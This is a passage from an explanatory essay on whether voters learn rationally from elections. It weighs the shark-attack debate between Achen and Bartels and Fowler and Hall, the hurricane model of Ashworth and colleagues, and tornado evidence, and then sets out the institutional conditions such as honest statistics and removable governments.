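Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels take a harsher view of voters in *Democracy for Realists* (2016). They argue that voters practise "blind retrospection", punishing incumbents for bad times whether or not the incumbents could have done anything about them. In their most famous example, sharks killed four people on or near the New Jersey coast in the summer of 1916. That November, President Woodrow Wilson did about 3 percentage points worse in the state's four beach counties than his results in the rest of the state would suggest.

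Fowler and Hall (2017), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, used all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States between 1872 and 2012 to compare counties with and without attacks in every presidential election of those years. The president's party did about half a point worse in counties with an attack, a difference that chance could easily explain. Of ten such analyses, which differed in the attacks and counties they counted, only one gave a statistically significant result, and no estimate exceeded one point in either direction.

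They also applied Achen and Bartels's method to nearly 600 state elections without shark attacks. In 32 percent of them, voting in coastal and inland counties diverged as much as it had in New Jersey. The difference was statistically significant by this method in 27 percent of the elections, although a sound test would find a significant difference in only about 5 percent.

Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, replied that they had never claimed that shark attacks in general influence elections. Unlike most shark attacks, those of 1916 emptied three quarters of the rooms in the seaside resorts at the height of the season, and people explicitly blamed Wilson for not solving the problem. They say the number that matters is how many elections are influenced by irrelevant events, whereas Fowler and Hall had measured how many of those events influence an election.

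Achen and Bartels also defended their choice of counties. Fowler and Hall had put Essex County back into the analysis, though its Democratic boss was Wilson's bitter enemy. In one version they had also counted all of New Jersey's coastal counties as beach counties, including Hudson, a county of docks and warehouses. Achen and Bartels have the stronger argument on these points because they give historical reasons for their choices.

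Achen and Bartels's answer to the 600 comparisons is weaker. They say it is well known that coastal counties differ politically from inland ones, and that this doesn't prove the sharks made no difference. That is true, but those differences make their own result much less informative. If the method finds a significant effect in 27 percent of cases without sharks, a significant effect in New Jersey can multiply the odds that sharks mattered by at most 3.7, compared with 20 for a test with a 5 percent false positive rate. This holds even if Fowler and Hall can't say what else might have moved the beach counties in 1916.

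Besides shark attacks, Achen and Bartels studied droughts and wet spells across the twentieth century and found that voters punished the president's party for them most of the time.

Scott Ashworth, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Amanda Friedenberg accept that such events affect elections but dispute that this makes voters irrational. Their example in *Learning about Voter Rationality* (2018) is a hurricane. No politician causes one, but the damage depends on how well the government has maintained the drains and prepared the emergency services. Suppose voters think the incumbent has a two in three chance of being good and the challenger one in two:

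1. Without a hurricane, voters learn nothing new and always re-elect the incumbent.
2. With a hurricane, they see how well prepared the government was, which in this simple example tells them whether the incumbent is good.
3. They keep the good incumbents and dismiss the bad ones, so one incumbent in three loses.

The voters use a hurricane to choose better, which raises the chance that the winner is good from two in three to five in six. A researcher would find that incumbents lose votes because of hurricanes, and might wrongly conclude that voters blame them for the weather.

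If voters expect the incumbent to be worse than the challenger, the effect reverses and a hurricane helps her. For example, if she has only a one in three chance of being good, she always loses without a hurricane but wins a third of the time with one. This result from Ashworth and colleagues gives researchers a way to test whether voters learn or blindly punish bad times. Voters who blindly punish should turn against every incumbent after a disaster, while voters who learn should sometimes turn towards an incumbent from whom they expected little.

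They also show when rational voters would ignore disasters. If a storm worsens every government's results by the same amount, whether the government is good or bad, voters can lower their standard by that amount, and the incumbent's chances stay the same. If good and bad governments cope differently, voters may learn more or less about the government than they would have without the storm, depending on how the damage arises.

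Evidence from tornadoes supports the idea that voters judge how the government responds to disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2010), in *Random Events, Economic Losses, and Retrospective Voting*, found that the president's party loses votes after tornadoes that cause economic damage, but apparently only if the government didn't declare a disaster. Deaths from tornadoes, which governments probably can't do much to prevent, had no such effect.

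The beach towns of 1916 are harder to defend in this way, because a shark attack is very weak evidence of how a president governs. But if such reactions don't favour one party, they only slow learning down, like the random errors in the roofer's notebook. Such errors are more serious in politics because they have so few rounds in which to cancel out.

### What voters need in order to learn

Some of the conditions for learning depend on a country's institutions rather than on how clever its voters are. One is that voters see honest results. From 2007, Argentina's government published inflation figures far below what independent economists measured. A government that can falsify its record is like the "nasty" experts described earlier, and it can easily fool voters who trust the best reported record. An independent statistical office and a free press are therefore as important to this kind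 of learning as the ballot.

Voters also need to know who is responsible for the results they see. Alexander Hamilton argued in the *Federalist* that sharing executive power among several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Larsen cites a large body of research showing that voters hold governments to account more when it is clear who controls policy.

Voters also need a real alternative. If only one party can win, regret is always zero, however badly that party governs, because it is the best party in the pool. An opposition is hardly better than none if it has no money or airtime, or if its leaders are in prison. Where opposition parties can win cities and regions, voters can see them govern before trusting them with the whole country. This is the closest elections come to full feedback.

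Above all, voters must be able to take power back. Hedge can recover from giving too much weight to the wrong expert because it can move that weight elsewhere the next day. If a government had a 2 percent chance in every term of making itself impossible to remove, the chance of this happening at least once in 20 terms would be 33 percent. After that, voters could no longer act on what they learned.

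Courts, a second chamber and independent election officials make this less likely. They also divide power, which makes it harder to see who is responsible for what. Where keeping a government removable conflicts with keeping responsibility clear, removability deserves priority, because blurred responsibility slows learning but does not stop it.

A good record doesn't justify relaxing this condition. An elected party governs in every term knowing that voters can dismiss it. If it governed well partly for that reason, its record doesn't show how it would govern without the threat, and ten more good terms under the same threat wouldn't show it either.
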